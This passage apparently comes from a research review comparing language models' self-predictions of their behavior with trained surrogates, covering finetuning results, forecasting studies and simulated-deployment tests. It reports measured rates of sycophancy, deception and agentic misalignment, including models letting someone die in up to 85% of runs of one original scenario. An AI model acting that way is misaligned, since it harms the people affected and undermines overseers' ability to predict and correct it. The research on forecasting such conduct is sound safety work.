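| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

Only Gemma's result is persuasive. DeepSeek's self-reports barely improved, and most of its apparent gain comes from the other predictor getting worse. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers' reliability filter rejects DiscrimEval behavior as too noisy to score. Training on differences raised Gemma's gain to 0.40 but made DeepSeek's slightly negative. Neither kind of training consistently improved self-reports about sycophancy or exam subjects.

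Training on single responses shows the limits most clearly:

| Model | Accuracy on single responses | Self-reports of rates, average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Training made these models far better at forecasting their responses to particular prompts but taught them almost nothing about how they tend to behave. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation consistent with self-simulation. While a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about its response, so training only has to teach it to report that information. No single pass through the network contains a rate across hundreds of situations, so training can only teach the model to associate a kind of question with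 a number.

They propose testing this by asking a model to forecast each question separately, averaging those forecasts, and comparing the average with a single forecast for the whole set. If the difficulty is in combining many possible responses, the average should be more accurate.

### Differences from a trained cross-prediction test

None of these finetuning experiments included a surrogate. Another model trained on Gemma's rates might have learned to forecast Gemma just as well, so Gemma's improvement isn't evidence of a self-prediction advantage.

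In the main comparisons, neither the target nor most of the outsiders had been trained on the target's behavior. The results therefore show how little models use self-knowledge when simply asked, but not what they could learn to report. Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at forecasting themselves before training.

Blandfort and Pawar nevertheless call the average of other models "a stronger control than an imitator trained on finite finetuning data". That is plausible for exam subjects, where models behave alike and the average uses other models' results in the test situations. A surrogate is not given the target's responses to the test prompts, so it has to generalize. But a surrogate trained on the target's records might capture what makes the target unusual, which the average can't do. On τ² policy, where the average had no predictive value, a surrogate would be the stronger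 control.

The average also requires results from other models in the same situations, so it can be used for a new model on an established evaluation but not for a situation that nobody has tested.

### Surrogates trained on choices and full runs

No study seems to have compared how well a self-predictor and a trained surrogate predict behavior in long agentic tasks. Several recent experiments train outside models on related problems.

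Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters to read one complete run of a reasoning model, including its written reasoning. One forecaster predicted how likely the model was to give the same answer if run again. Another predicted how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. For Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecasters' rank correlations with the measured results were far higher than those of stronger models that read the same runs without training:

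| Forecast | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer if run again | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Effect of removing part of the prompt | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Each forecaster began as a copy of the target. In experiments with another target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, forecasters that started from the target's weights did better than those that started from random weights. For removing part of the prompt, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.53, respectively. This shows that prior training helps, but Levy and colleagues didn't try starting from a different trained model of similar ability, so it is unclear whether a forecaster also benefits from being a copy of its target.

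The forecasters also needed training examples from the kind of task they were forecasting. One trained on factual claims and math problems could barely predict which logic puzzles OLMo would answer consistently (0.005). After up to 600 steps of training on logic puzzles, its score rose to 0.44. All of these tasks have short answers, so they are very different from tests of lying or rule-breaking.

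#### Matching choices and matching rates

A surrogate can forecast individual choices well and still get the rate wrong. Suppose a target has a 60% chance of agreeing to a request in every situation. A surrogate that always forecasts "agree" is right 60% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy, but its forecasts imply a rate of 100%. A surrogate that forecasts "agree" at random 60% of the time matches the rate, but only 52% of its forecasts are right.

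*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports this problem in a simulation of how opinions spread. The researchers trained stand-ins for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that need less compute, using about 400,000 of its decisions per topic. One was a finetuned language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Versions with similar accuracy on single decisions differed several-fold in how far their overall distribution of decisions was from Gemini's.

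Some errors may also appear only when a surrogate replaces the target. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), researchers fitted a statistical surrogate to the choices of a language model that played all 17 members of a group. With one type of input, the surrogate correctly forecast that the model would stay put when the other members were arranged symmetrically, but it made the same forecast for arrangements that arose during group runs, in which the model moved. The researchers had to revise the surrogate before testing it on 44 new runs.

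#### Imitating another agent's habits

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) recorded how 18 agents handled 86 everyday tasks and classified 23 habits, such as whether an agent asks clarifying questions before it answers. Fourteen of the models described their own habits in a questionnaire. They correctly named their most common behavior for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The study didn't test how well other models' habits would have predicted the same behavior. That would probably have been a much harder baseline to beat, since the profiles of two models overlapped by about 80% on average.

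They also finetuned Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5, the model least like Gemma. Gemma's overlap with Opus was 60.4% before training and 60.1% or 60.7% afterward, depending on the training method, so it would have been no better as a stand-in for Opus. This evidence comes from one small model and is indirect, because a surrogate wouldn't need to adopt Opus's habits to forecast them. But it suggests that a surrogate for agentic conduct should learn to answer questions about the target rather than act like it.

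#### Forecasting the effect of training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of how finetuning would change a model's conduct. The predictor received a finetuning dataset and judged whether training on it would make a given model more prone to a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The researchers measured these failures with multiple-choice questions.

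On this task, target models forecasting their own future behavior had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. An outside model finetuned on earlier outcomes reached 0.682. The best method, which reached 0.801, combined a few simple statistics with a language model's ratings of how strongly the dataset encouraged misbehavior. Chen and colleagues caution that the targets were weaker models than the outside forecasters, so the targets' poor results may reflect weak forecasting skill in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

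Neither outside method used data on how the targets responded to finetuning. The training outcomes came from twelve weaker models, and the test used five stronger ones with new datasets. The best method also relied almost entirely on how strongly the data pushed a model toward misbehavior in general. As with forecasts based on the average behavior of other models, an outsider could forecast fairly well without knowing much about the particular target.

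#### Running the target on invented situations

Anyone who can run the target can test it on simulated situations instead of using surrogates or self-reports. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this method to 20 categories of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. Its hypothesis was that forecast rates would generally be within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use.

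Blandfort and Pawar tried a simpler version, in which GPT-5.5 wrote scenarios from a description of each situation. The target's behavior in these scenarios correlated with its measured rates at only +0.14 on average. For agentic misalignment, the correlation was +0.56, and this method did better than any other.

Giving GPT-5.5 the original prompts to work from lowered the agentic misalignment score to +0.27. The new scenarios copied the originals' format, such as an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. Targets behaved well in nearly every imitation of the scenarios where a model could let someone die, although some had misbehaved in up to 85% of runs of the original.
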